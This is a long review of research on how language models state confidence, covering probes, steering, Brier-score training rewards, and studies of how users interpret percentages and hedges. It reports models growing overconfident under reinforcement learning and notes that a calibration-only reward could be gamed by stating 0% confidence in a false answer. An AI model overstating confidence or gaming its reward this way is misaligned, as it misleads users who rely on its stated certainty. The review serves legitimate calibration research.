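This argument explains why models fail to admit ignorance better than it explains why the percentages they state are too high. A test that grades only the answer gives a guess the same score whether the model adds "30% sure" or "95% sure", so it rewards neither exaggeration nor honesty. The argument is also about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues did not test it by training models under the two scoring rules and comparing them.

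Reinforcement learning for reasoning, which often uses the same all-or-nothing score as its reward, provides more direct evidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that models became more confident during this training and more overconfident on mathematics problems. They were already poorly calibrated before the training, with an ECE above 0.3 in every model tested.

### Information that the stated number leaves out

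A model may have information about its chance of being right even when the percentage it states is a poor estimate. As it processes text, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can search for information that doesn't appear in its answer.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times and recorded the share of answers that were right. Then they fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict that share. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the share of right answers, although nobody had asked the model about its confidence. They fitted a second probe to the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

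Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, in which case activations can change along one without changing along the other. The similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions stayed below 0.04 throughout the network, so the model's stated confidence seemed to depend on something almost unrelated to the best available information about its accuracy.

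The result depends partly on how one defines the directions. When Miao and Ungar compared average activations for high and low values instead, the similarity reached 0.26. It fell as low as −0.63, meaning the two directions were partly opposed, when they used a single prompt to have the model rate its chances and then solve the problem. Because the rating came first, this result may not apply to a user who gets an answer and then asks how sure the model is.

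Miao and Ungar showed that the confidence direction affects what the model writes by adding multiples of it to the activations, a technique called steering. On mathematics problems, this moved Mistral 7B's average stated confidence from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%. Directions from the base models also steered their post-trained versions, which suggests post-training hadn't erased the mechanism.

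They then adjusted the steering for each question so that the stated confidence would match the accuracy probe's estimate. The table shows the resulting calibration errors on mathematics problems.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 |

Miao and Ungar summarize this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, though the figures for individual models range more widely. The figures describe a model's chance of solving a problem over many attempts, not whether a particular answer is true. Much of the improvement also comes from the probe, and a developer could show its estimates to users without any steering.

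Miao and Ungar may go too far in concluding that models have the knowledge they need and fail to express it. They trained their probe on graded answers, so it could have picked up signs of a question's topic or difficulty that happen to predict errors. Such signs are useful to a developer, but they aren't necessarily a judgement the model made and left out of its answer.

A small model's stated confidence may carry almost no information about its accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) cites earlier tests in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asked for a percentage. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, did so for 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions, although it got 43% of them wrong. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55 on these questions, compared with 0.70 for a measure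 based on its token probabilities and 0.81 for a probe of its activations.

### When internal confidence is also wrong

Even a faithful report of internal confidence can mislead, because repeated answers reveal an error only when they vary.

Kalai and colleagues give examples of an error that varies between attempts and one that is more consistent. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for a co-author's birthday, and it gave three different wrong dates, so anyone who repeated the question would have noticed the problem. They also asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK". The right answer is one, but the model replied "2" or "3" in all ten trials, so at least half of its replies gave the same wrong number.

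The two mistakes have different causes. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned it has many equally plausible dates to choose from. The letter-counting error is more systematic, perhaps because the model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

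Consistent errors seem common enough to matter. Meyer and colleagues compared two models' trivia answers with three further attempts at each question. All three attempts supported the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, but these numbers are too small for a reliable rate. Cacioli asked Gemma 3 4B each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and it got 36.5% of them wrong every time. Some of those wrong answers may have varied between attempts, so the share of questions with the same mistake every time could be lower.

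Ambiguous questions cause the opposite problem. A model can look unsure when each of its answers is right for one reading of the question, as with the ten-dollar bill. Hedges can mislead in the same way. When Sadi and colleagues removed a key detail from their questions, hedging on correct answers doubled to 16.4%, so the extra hedges did little to separate correct guesses from wrong ones.

Making a model's words match its internal confidence cannot fix either problem. A developer needs evidence from outside the model, such as graded answers, to lower the model's confidence in a mistake it always makes.

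### Training a model to state its chance of being right

Reinforcement learning can use graded answers to reward accurate confidence as well as correct answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, give an answer, discuss its uncertainty and state a confidence. They took the usual reward of one point for a right answer and subtracted the answer's Brier score. If *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is y − (p − y)². An answer with a chance *q* of being right has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², so its average reward is

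q − [q(1 − q) + (p − q)²] = q² − (p − q)²

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, q. Its average reward is then q², which is largest for the answer most likely to be correct. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns an average of 0.09 if the model states 30% confidence, but loses an average of 0.40 if it states 100%.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the reward measured only the accuracy of the confidence, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously false answer and stating 0% confidence in it. Damani and colleagues note that this could happen with some earlier training methods.

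Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| | HotpotQA: right | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
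| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The figures in the middle row are what you would expect from a model that always states 100%. It is right 63% of the time, so its confidence is 37 points too high, and that confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all. Adding the Brier score almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than a point. In a separate experiment with mathematics problems, it reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. However, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward noticeably reduces accuracy.

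On the other question sets, the model's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as on HotpotQA, but its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. The derivation helps explain this rise. It shows which percentage earns the most reward on the training questions, and a model can earn that reward by learning which features of those questions go with errors. On other questions, the same features may go with a different error rate, and no reward corrects the percentages there. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error is often still high on unfamiliar tasks, and that the model may give high confidence to several answers that contradict one another.

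A model may also fail to learn to state low percentages because it rarely writes them. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes, so if "30%" appears once in a thousand answers, training has few chances to reinforce it, even when it would have earned more than "95%". Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three reasoning models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses before this training.

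They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with Damani and colleagues' reward. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not rise, because the model mostly gave one of a few high percentages as its confidence. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues had seen AUROC improve, perhaps because they started from a base model, while Qwen3-8B had already been post-trained.

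Wang and colleagues address this by teaching the model to use a wider range of confidence percentages before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's grade, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, its right responses get a target of 65% and its wrong ones 15%, which average 30% over all responses. They then select equal numbers of responses for each target, so that low percentages appear in training as often as high ones. Across 16 sets of mathematics and general reasoning problems, this reduced calibration error and improved discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, including several from 2026.

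When Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B with almost no examples of low confidence, the model's stated confidence became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli had originally planned to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was right, and nearly all of these had a target confidence of 95%. This training lowered the model's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.51. After Cacioli added the questions that the model got wrong, AUROC rose to 0.77, but the model gave nearly every answer one of two percentages. Answers marked "95%" were right 77% of the time, and those marked "5%" were right 22% of the time. The model's accuracy on trivia also fell by 7.5 points. On a multiple-choice test outside the training data, its AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.62.

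These training experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and questions whose answers a program could check. A chatbot's advice about a lease or a sore knee often has no answer key, so developers can't calculate the reward the same way. They would have to hope that calibration learned on trivia and mathematics carries over to such advice.

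## What do users take a model's confidence to mean?

Some users read "85% confident" as an 85% chance that the answer is right. Others take it as a measure of how much of the answer is right or how closely the answer follows a source, or as a sign that the chatbot has checked its work. So even a well-calibrated percentage can mislead people. In experiments, signs of confidence usually shift people's judgements in the expected direction, but sometimes by much less than the percentages justify.

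### Four readings of a percentage

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 for an hour each. They showed the users mock-ups of a conversation about a medicine's side effects, in which one reply was marked as high confidence and another as low. Some mock-ups used the words "high" and "low", and others used 85% and 30%.

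All eight people wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the probability that the response was correct. Others took it as the proportion of the response that was accurate, or that came from the cited source. One person said it suggested that the response was "100% accurate to what the source said". Another, who thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

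These readings call for different actions. Suppose an answer about a medicine makes 20 separate statements and has "85% confident" printed underneath.

| Reading of "85%" | What the reader would conclude |
|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is right | There is a 15% chance that the answer is wrong |
| Share of the answer that is right | Three of the 20 statements are wrong |
| Share that matches the source | Three statements don't come from the source, and the source may be wrong about the rest |
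| Proof of checking | There is no need to look anything up |

The first two readings can contradict each other. If three of the 20 statements are wrong, the whole answer has no chance of being right. Most calibration tests avoid this problem by using short answers that a grader can mark right or wrong. A chatbot's answer often runs to several paragraphs, so a user may reasonably wonder whether the percentage applies to the whole answer or to a typical sentence.

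Several people switched between interpretations during the interview. They may never have had to define a chatbot's confidence before. The mock-ups may also have influenced them, because one included a pop-up explaining that the rating depended on the quality of the sources.

Most of the eight preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because numbers seemed more exact, though some objected that a percentage is vague unless someone explains how the system calculated it. The preference fits older research, which Ulmer and colleagues review, in which speakers tended to prefer words and listeners tended to prefer numbers. But people who prefer numbers can still expect too much of them. One 17-year-old said he would want the figure to be 100% for a question about his health, which an honest system could almost never give.

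Some people had a more modest use for the model's confidence. The same 17-year-old said he could use it to judge "how much research I should put in myself". That requires the percentage to have good discrimination, but not good calibration.

Interviews like these can show that an interpretation exists and how people reason from it, but eight people under 30 are too few to estimate even roughly how common it is.

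### What "possible" means to different people

Words leave even more room for disagreement. Ulmer and colleagues report that the probabilities for "possible" ranged from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%, in studies of how people use and understand the word. If a chatbot writes that a tablet is "possibly" causing someone's headaches, one reader may dismiss the idea and another may stop taking the tablet.

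In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belém, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people to put numbers on uncertainty phrases. The phrases appeared in statements that nobody could verify, so that people's knowledge of the subject would not affect their numbers. On average, people gave stronger phrases higher numbers, in much the same order as in earlier studies. Averages can make people look more consistent than they are, though. A developer could rely on most readers to understand that "likely" is stronger than "possible", but not on any particular reader to take "likely" to mean 70%.

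The probability that people attach to a word like "likely" also depends on the event it describes. In a 1986 study that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people took the same expression to mean a higher probability when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. For example, "rain is likely" might suggest 80% in a wet month and 60% in a dry one.

Readers can sensibly judge a hedged answer partly by how often chatbots are right about the subject, since the chance that the answer is wrong depends on that base rate. Someone who knows that chatbots are usually right about capital cities can take "I think it's Canberra" as a fairly safe answer. But a reader who overestimates how often chatbots are right about a subject will trust their hedged answers too much.

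The seriousness of an event also affects how likely people think it is when they read a word like "possible". In a 2006 study, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. Speakers tend to hedge more about serious matters, so listeners may be allowing for the chance that a doctor is softening bad news. If a chatbot used "possible" to mean the same probability for both conditions, its readers would then overestimate the chance of deafness.

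These studies asked about the probability of events, not the probability that an answer is wrong. Someone who fully trusts a chatbot may read "deafness is a possible side effect" and put the risk at 40% when the true rate is one in 10,000.

### Few people ask a chatbot how sure it is

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. The sample was designed to resemble the adult population in age, gender, race and education. About 95% said they checked chatbots' answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did.

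The most common checks were looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot gave, and seeing what other people had written about the topic. Asking the chatbot for a confidence level and comparing several chatbots were among the least common. Yet 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, and 77% said the same about legal matters. Even for everyday needs such as recipes and travel plans, 59% said it was important.

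People who don't ask a chatbot how confident it is may want it to warn them unprompted, may doubt that it can judge its own answers, or may never have thought to ask. The survey did not cover these reasons or what people thought a confidence level would mean. It does show that most users rarely see a stated percentage unless the product displays one.

### High and low confidence barely change ratings

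In June 2025, Warren and colleagues tested confidence indicators on 5,151 American chatbot users. Each person saw a screenshot of one question and one answer, which was correct for some people and incorrect for others. The question was about caring for a snake plant, calculating a block's acceleration, or dosing labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure.

About 4,100 of the participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which was a small label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence such as "Plant experts agree" with icons for sources. The others saw only source icons or no indicator. Everyone then rated the answer from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate").

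People who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer 3.77 on average, and people who saw a low-confidence indicator rated it 3.62. The difference is about one-sixth of the standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings varied from person to person. Someone's rating would therefore hardly help you guess which indicator they had seen.

Among the same people, correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. The indicators made about as much difference as whether the answer was correct, mainly because people had trouble spotting the errors. The incorrect medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the dose in the correct answer. The incorrect physics answer multiplied the force by the mass instead of dividing.

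We can compare this result with what would happen if people adopted the percentage as their own estimate. Suppose someone would give a right answer a rating of *R* and a wrong one a rating of *W*. If they think the answer has a probability *p* of being right, their average rating should be p × R + (1 − p) × W. Then

rating at 85% − rating at 30% = 0.55 × (R − W)

A person who rates right answers 5 and wrong answers 3 ("partially accurate" on the scale) should produce a difference of 1.1 points, about seven times the difference in the experiment.

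The comparison is rough because the 0.15 points are an average over all four kinds of indicator, and three of them had no percentage. However, Warren and colleagues found no significant difference between the four in how much high or low confidence mattered. People could also use their own knowledge. Someone who remembers that acceleration is force divided by mass can check the physics answer without looking at the label. A person can also understand "85%" as a probability but not believe it.

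The claim that users take a chatbot's confidence as a measure of how likely it is to be wrong is too strong. The interviews show that this is one common-sense reading among several, and the experiment suggests that people do not simply adopt the percentage as their own belief. Participants weren't asked what they took the percentage to mean, so the experiment can't show which reading they had in mind. It also doesn't favour the reading that "85%" means 85% of the answer is right, since that reading too would lead people to rate answers marked 85% and 30% very differently.

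The form of the indicator made little difference. Before people learned whether the answer was right, they trusted the chatbot slightly less if they saw a percentage than if they saw a label, even though most interviewees had preferred percentages. In Warren and colleagues' analysis, the effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics, which gives little support to their suggestion that confidence indicators had weaker effects on medical questions.

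After the first ratings, the researchers told people whether the answer was right. Trust in the chatbot rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 points among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that a confident mistake breaks an expectation that the indicator created. Ulmer and colleagues similarly describe people finding confident speakers persuasive at first but thinking less of them once they turn out to be wrong. But part of the larger fall may have occurred simply because people who trusted the chatbot more at the start had more trust to lose.

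The experiment probably understates the effect that confidence indicators can have. People judged a single screenshot, so they had no other answer to compare it with, and nothing depended on whether they judged it correctly.

### What people infer from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed each of 301 participants 40 questions with a model's answers and, in most cases, its explanations. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Participants did not see the models' internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

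In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, 179 other people read versions in which the researchers had told the models to say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The researchers then kept only people's estimates for explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. The table compares the estimates from both experiments with the models' internal confidence.

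| | Internal confidence | People: ordinary explanations | People: matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ECE (lower is better)** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o, small version | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| **AUROC (higher is better)** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, small version | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

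The calibration gap is the difference between the first two columns in the upper half of the table. It was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, mostly because people thought the models were right more often than they were. The gap was only 0.02 on the trivia questions, but people's estimates still differed from the model's confidence, since the model was somewhat underconfident and people again tended to be overconfident.

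The corresponding difference in AUROC, which Steyvers and colleagues call the discrimination gap, was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models. People who read ordinary explanations could separate right answers from wrong ones only a little better than chance, and the models' token probabilities separated them much better.

The choice of questions probably made people look more overconfident than they would be in everyday use. The researchers wanted questions that covered the full range of the models' internal confidence, so they included many that were hard for the models. The small version of GPT-4o was right on 63% of the selected trivia questions but on 85% of the larger set they came from. Someone who expected it to perform as well as usual would have overestimated it here. The choice of questions would not explain why people had trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

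For all three models, participants gave the lowest estimates after "not sure", higher ones after "somewhat sure" and the highest after "sure". They agreed only moderately about the size of the differences. Across the nine combinations of wording and length, the average correlation between pairs of participants was about 0.55 for each set of exam questions and 0.34 for trivia.

Each increase in the length of an explanation also made people more confident in the answer, but the extra text did not help them find errors. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", in about nine words. Average AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest responses. Readers can easily take a detailed explanation as a sign that the answer is right, but a model can also write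 at length about a wrong answer.

Matching the wording to internal confidence reduced people's calibration error for every model and helped people separate right answers from wrong ones. On the trivia questions, their calibration error fell below that of the model's internal confidence. But no participant used a system whose wording always matched, because the researchers created the match afterwards by leaving out estimates people made when the wording didn't match. They also used the same data to choose the levels of internal confidence at which the wording changed from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure", which may make the improvement look larger. For GPT-3.5, averaging over all the levels they tried gives an ECE of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.65, both still better than people achieved with ordinary explanations.

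Some of the effect may have come from the arguments in the explanations. The researchers got uncertain explanations by asking the model to write why it was not sure. In one example about two colliding carts, the model cast doubt on the correct answer, A, and ended by stating that the answer was D. A reader might well lose confidence after that, whatever they thought "not sure" meant. The shortest versions avoid this problem because they had no such arguments.

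Matched wording helped people tell when the model might be wrong, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Even when people could tell that the model might be wrong, they usually didn't know the right answer and had to choose one anyway.

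Steyvers and colleagues asked people for a probability, so their study shows that people can turn a model's wording into an estimate of its accuracy, but not that they would do so without being asked.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But...*, tested how people respond to hedges when they can look things up. In September 2023, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Three of four groups also saw answers from a fictional search engine, which got four questions right and four wrong. One of these groups saw no hedges. Another saw half of the answers begin with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and the third saw half begin with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

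| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Right answer | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Same answer when the AI was wrong (estimate) | 67% | 52% | 60% | 34% |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often than people who saw none, and they got more questions right. Their confidence in its answers was also about 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects on all three measures, none of them statistically significant.

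The last row is an estimate of how much overreliance remained. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who rejects a wrong answer must give the right one. Since the AI was wrong half the time,

share of wrong answers accepted = 0.5 + agreement − accuracy

By this calculation, first-person hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers from about two-thirds to about half. People without AI help gave the same wrong answers about a third of the time, so the hedges removed a little less than half of the excess over that rate. These estimates are rough because the published percentages are adjusted averages rather than simple counts, but they are consistent with Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the hedges reduced overreliance without eliminating it.

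The AI was right only half the time, so people who saw its answers without hedges did worse than people who had no AI. Hedges might help less, or do some harm, with a search engine that is nearly always right.

Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. People still treated the hedges as warnings about particular answers. In the first-person group, average confidence in the AI's answer was 3.44 when it was hedged and 3.88 when it wasn't. People in this group also reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. One participant wrote that when the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time."

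This is good evidence that people take a hedge as a sign of possible error. They were mistaken here, since the hedges were unrelated to the errors, but the hedges still seem to have helped by making people check. A chatbot that hedged its wrong answers more often than its right ones could lead people to check the answers that need it.

The study does not show that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. Only first-person hedges had a significant effect compared with no hedges, but the two kinds did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. People in the impersonal group agreed with 71% of the hedged answers and 85% of the others, a larger drop than in the first-person group. The two kinds differed most clearly in people's willingness to use the system again, which was lower with first-person hedges than with impersonal hedges or none. This gives companies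 a commercial reason to avoid first-person hedges, even if those phrases help users find errors.

### How much a hedge changes what people do

Hedges also reduced reliance in other experiments, but by very different amounts. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used a simulated trivia game in which people scored points by deciding when to rely on an AI. 4% relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", while 52% relied on "I'm pretty sure it's", 88% on "I'm sure it's" and 96% on "I am certain it's". Each experiment had only 25 people, so one person's choice changes a figure by 4 points, but the difference between the extremes is far too large to be due to chance.

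Players of the trivia game treated confidence as an important sign of error, whereas Warren and colleagues' participants hardly changed their ratings. The tasks may explain much of this difference. The trivia players had points at stake and could compare many phrases, while Warren and colleagues' participants saw one indicator next to a full answer and made no decision. Kim and colleagues' results fall between the two. Their participants saw both hedged and unhedged answers and had to commit to an answer, but they could also look for evidence elsewhere.

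Asking people only how much they trust a model's answers can miss differences in how often they agree with it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), four groups saw a model's uncertainty presented in different ways, such as for each token or for the whole response. Their average confidence in the model's answers did not differ significantly, ranging from 3.44 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, but the group that saw uncertainty for each token agreed with the model more often.

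In ordinary conversations, users show only slightly more doubt when a chatbot hedges. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges in which a user replied to a chatbot's answer, from two collections of real conversations. They used a language model to classify the replies as checks (such as "Are you sure?"), challenges (such as offering a correction) or acceptance (such as carrying on). Among the 368,644 replies to answers that a user could have checked, 28.7% were checks or challenges.

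Relative to acceptances, checks were 10% more common after answers with uncertain wording than after other answers, and challenges were 4% more common. For example, if users normally checked 10 answers for every 70 they accepted, they would check 11 for every 70 when the wording was uncertain. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, checks were 8% more common after uncertain wording and challenges were 14% less common, again relative to acceptances. Perhaps users who are told that a fix might not work are more inclined to ask about it than to object.

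These figures don't show that the hedges caused the checking. Chatbots may hedge more on difficult questions, which users would have doubted anyway, although Biswas and Lin adjusted for topic, model and answer length. They also couldn't tell whether the answers were right. A user who looked something up in another tab would usually count as accepting the answer, so actual checking could be much more common.

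People's behaviour shows whether a signal makes them more careful, which matters more in practice than how they would define it. But behaviour is a poor guide to what they think the signal means, because it also depends on how serious a mistake would be and how much effort checking takes. Two people may both take "I think" to mean a 20% chance of error, but the one settling an argument about a film accepts the answer, while the one about to give a child some medicine calls a pharmacist.

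## Why do people read confidence as the chance of being right?

People learn what confidence means mostly from other people, whose confidence is often a fair guide to whether they are right. A chatbot meets only some of the conditions that make confidence a fair guide. A percentage also looks like a claim about how often the chatbot is wrong, and few users check enough answers to find out when that claim is false.

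Most of the research on confidence between people is about whom they believe. It helps explain why people believe a confident answer more readily than a doubtful one, but it is less useful for explaining why they would take "85%" to mean an 85% chance.

### Confidence between people

Suppose two friends disagree about the capital of Australia. One is certain it's Canberra, and the other has a feeling it's Sydney. A listener who knows nothing about Australia would do well to believe the friend who is certain. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) describe a 1984 study that measured how closely each person's confidence tracked the accuracy of their answers. The average correlation was 0.48, which is substantial because even perfectly calibrated confidence can have a correlation of only 0.4 with being right. Smith and colleagues doubted that the result extends to eyewitnesses, who may fill in details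 because they were there and feel they ought to know.

People can trust confidence more than they should. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was moderate and reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also thought that this adviser knew more and, in the experiment that tested it, had more often been right about whether a stock would rise. Price and Stone call this a confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

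The heuristic helps explain why someone would trust an answer marked "90%" more than one marked "60%", even if they don't think that answers marked "90%" are right nine times in ten.

People are also more likely to seek advice from a confident adviser, and less likely to seek it when they are confident in their own abilities, according to research reviewed in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025). If the same is true of chatbots, people will often ask them questions whose answers they can't judge well.

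### The cost of being confidently wrong

People can lose credibility by expressing too much confidence. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) reports that an error damages a witness's credibility more if the witness was confident about it. In one experiment, summarized by the British Psychological Society, people at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

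In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)*, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) had people choose which of two opposing witnesses to believe. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choices, which depended on whether a witness's confidence had matched their accuracy. MacCoun and colleagues conclude that people assume confidence is a sign of being right when they know nothing else about a speaker, but rely on it less once they have evidence of how well that speaker's confidence matches their accuracy.

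People who show confidence only through their manner can escape the penalty for being wrong. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, compared people who stated their confidence in words with people who showed it in other ways, such as tone of voice or posture. Both made a better first impression than cautious people. After learning that the confident people had performed poorly, participants rated the cautious people above those who had stated their confidence, but still below those who had only acted confident. That remaining advantage disappeared when the confident manner was clearly tied to a claim that participants could see was false. Tenney and colleagues explain the advantage by "plausible deniability", meaning that nobody can tell exactly how sure someone was from a loud voice.

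A chatbot's fluent, unhedged answer is in some ways like a person's confident manner. If the answer is wrong, the user can't point to a false claim of certainty. A percentage is more specific, but "90%" allows for one error in ten, so no single mistake proves it wrong. To check a model's percentages, a user has to count how often its answers are right at each one.

Users lose trust in a chatbot that makes a mistake, and in Warren and colleagues' experiment they lost slightly more if it had appeared confident. Losing credibility gives a witness a reason to be more careful next time, but a chatbot's behavior usually changes only when its developer changes the model or its instructions. The developer may have commercial reasons to keep it sounding confident.

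A speaker's confidence may also have been raised by something else before listeners hear it. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how this could happen with eyewitnesses. An officer might show a witness a lineup of only suspects, and the witness might pick one with low confidence. If the officer then said the choice was clearly right, the witness would express more confidence the next time. By the trial, the jury would see an honest witness identify the wrong person with high confidence. Chatbot users are in a similar position, because post-training can make a model sound surer without making it right more often, and users see only the trained model.

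### Seeing confidence that nobody expressed

People also perceive confidence when nobody states it. Colombatto and Fleming (2026) studied this in seven experiments, reported in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*. In the first, 113 people looked at pairs of speckled images, where one image in each pair also contained a faint striped pattern. They watched another person or a robot choose an image, then guessed how confident the chooser was on a scale from 0 to 100.

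Participants thought quick choices were more confident than slow ones. On average, they rated the chooser's confidence at 55 when the choice was correct and 45 when it was wrong. When the pattern was easier to see, they gave higher ratings to correct choices and slightly lower ratings to wrong ones. People's confidence in their own choices varies in the same way, presumably because someone who makes a mistake on an easy question often notices it.

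Judging people by how confident they seem is sensible, but it relies on them showing some doubt when they are wrong, and chatbots often don't do that. A chatbot's speed is also a poor clue, because it depends on things like the length of the reply and how busy the company's computers are.

Colombatto and Fleming generated the behaviour of the person and the machine in the same way, so neither was more accurate or faster overall. In most of the experiments, participants still thought the machine was more confident.

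| What the agent did | Description of the machine | Confidence attributed to the machine | Confidence attributed to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a faint pattern, behaving like a human | Robot | 54 | 46 |
| Found a faint pattern, behaving like a machine | Robot | 64 | 52 |
| Found a faint pattern, behaving like a machine | Computer algorithm | 57 | 48 |
| Chose the country with the larger or smaller population | Computer algorithm | 63 | 59 |
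| Named the emotion on a face | Computer algorithm | 70 | 70 |

The gap was largest for finding patterns in images, which people may expect machines to do well. It was smaller for general knowledge, and there was no significant difference overall for emotions. In the emotions task, however, people gave higher ratings to whichever they watched second, the human or the algorithm. Some participants said afterwards that the humans' choices had surprised them, so seeing a person make apparent mistakes may have raised their opinion of the algorithm.

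The last experiment tested whether beliefs about accuracy cause the difference. Participants watched two algorithms make 44 choices each and learned whether each choice was right. One algorithm was right 54% of the time and the other 79%. Then both were right about 65% of the time, and participants no longer learned the results. They rated the previously better algorithm as more confident, at 58.9 compared with 55.1 for the other.

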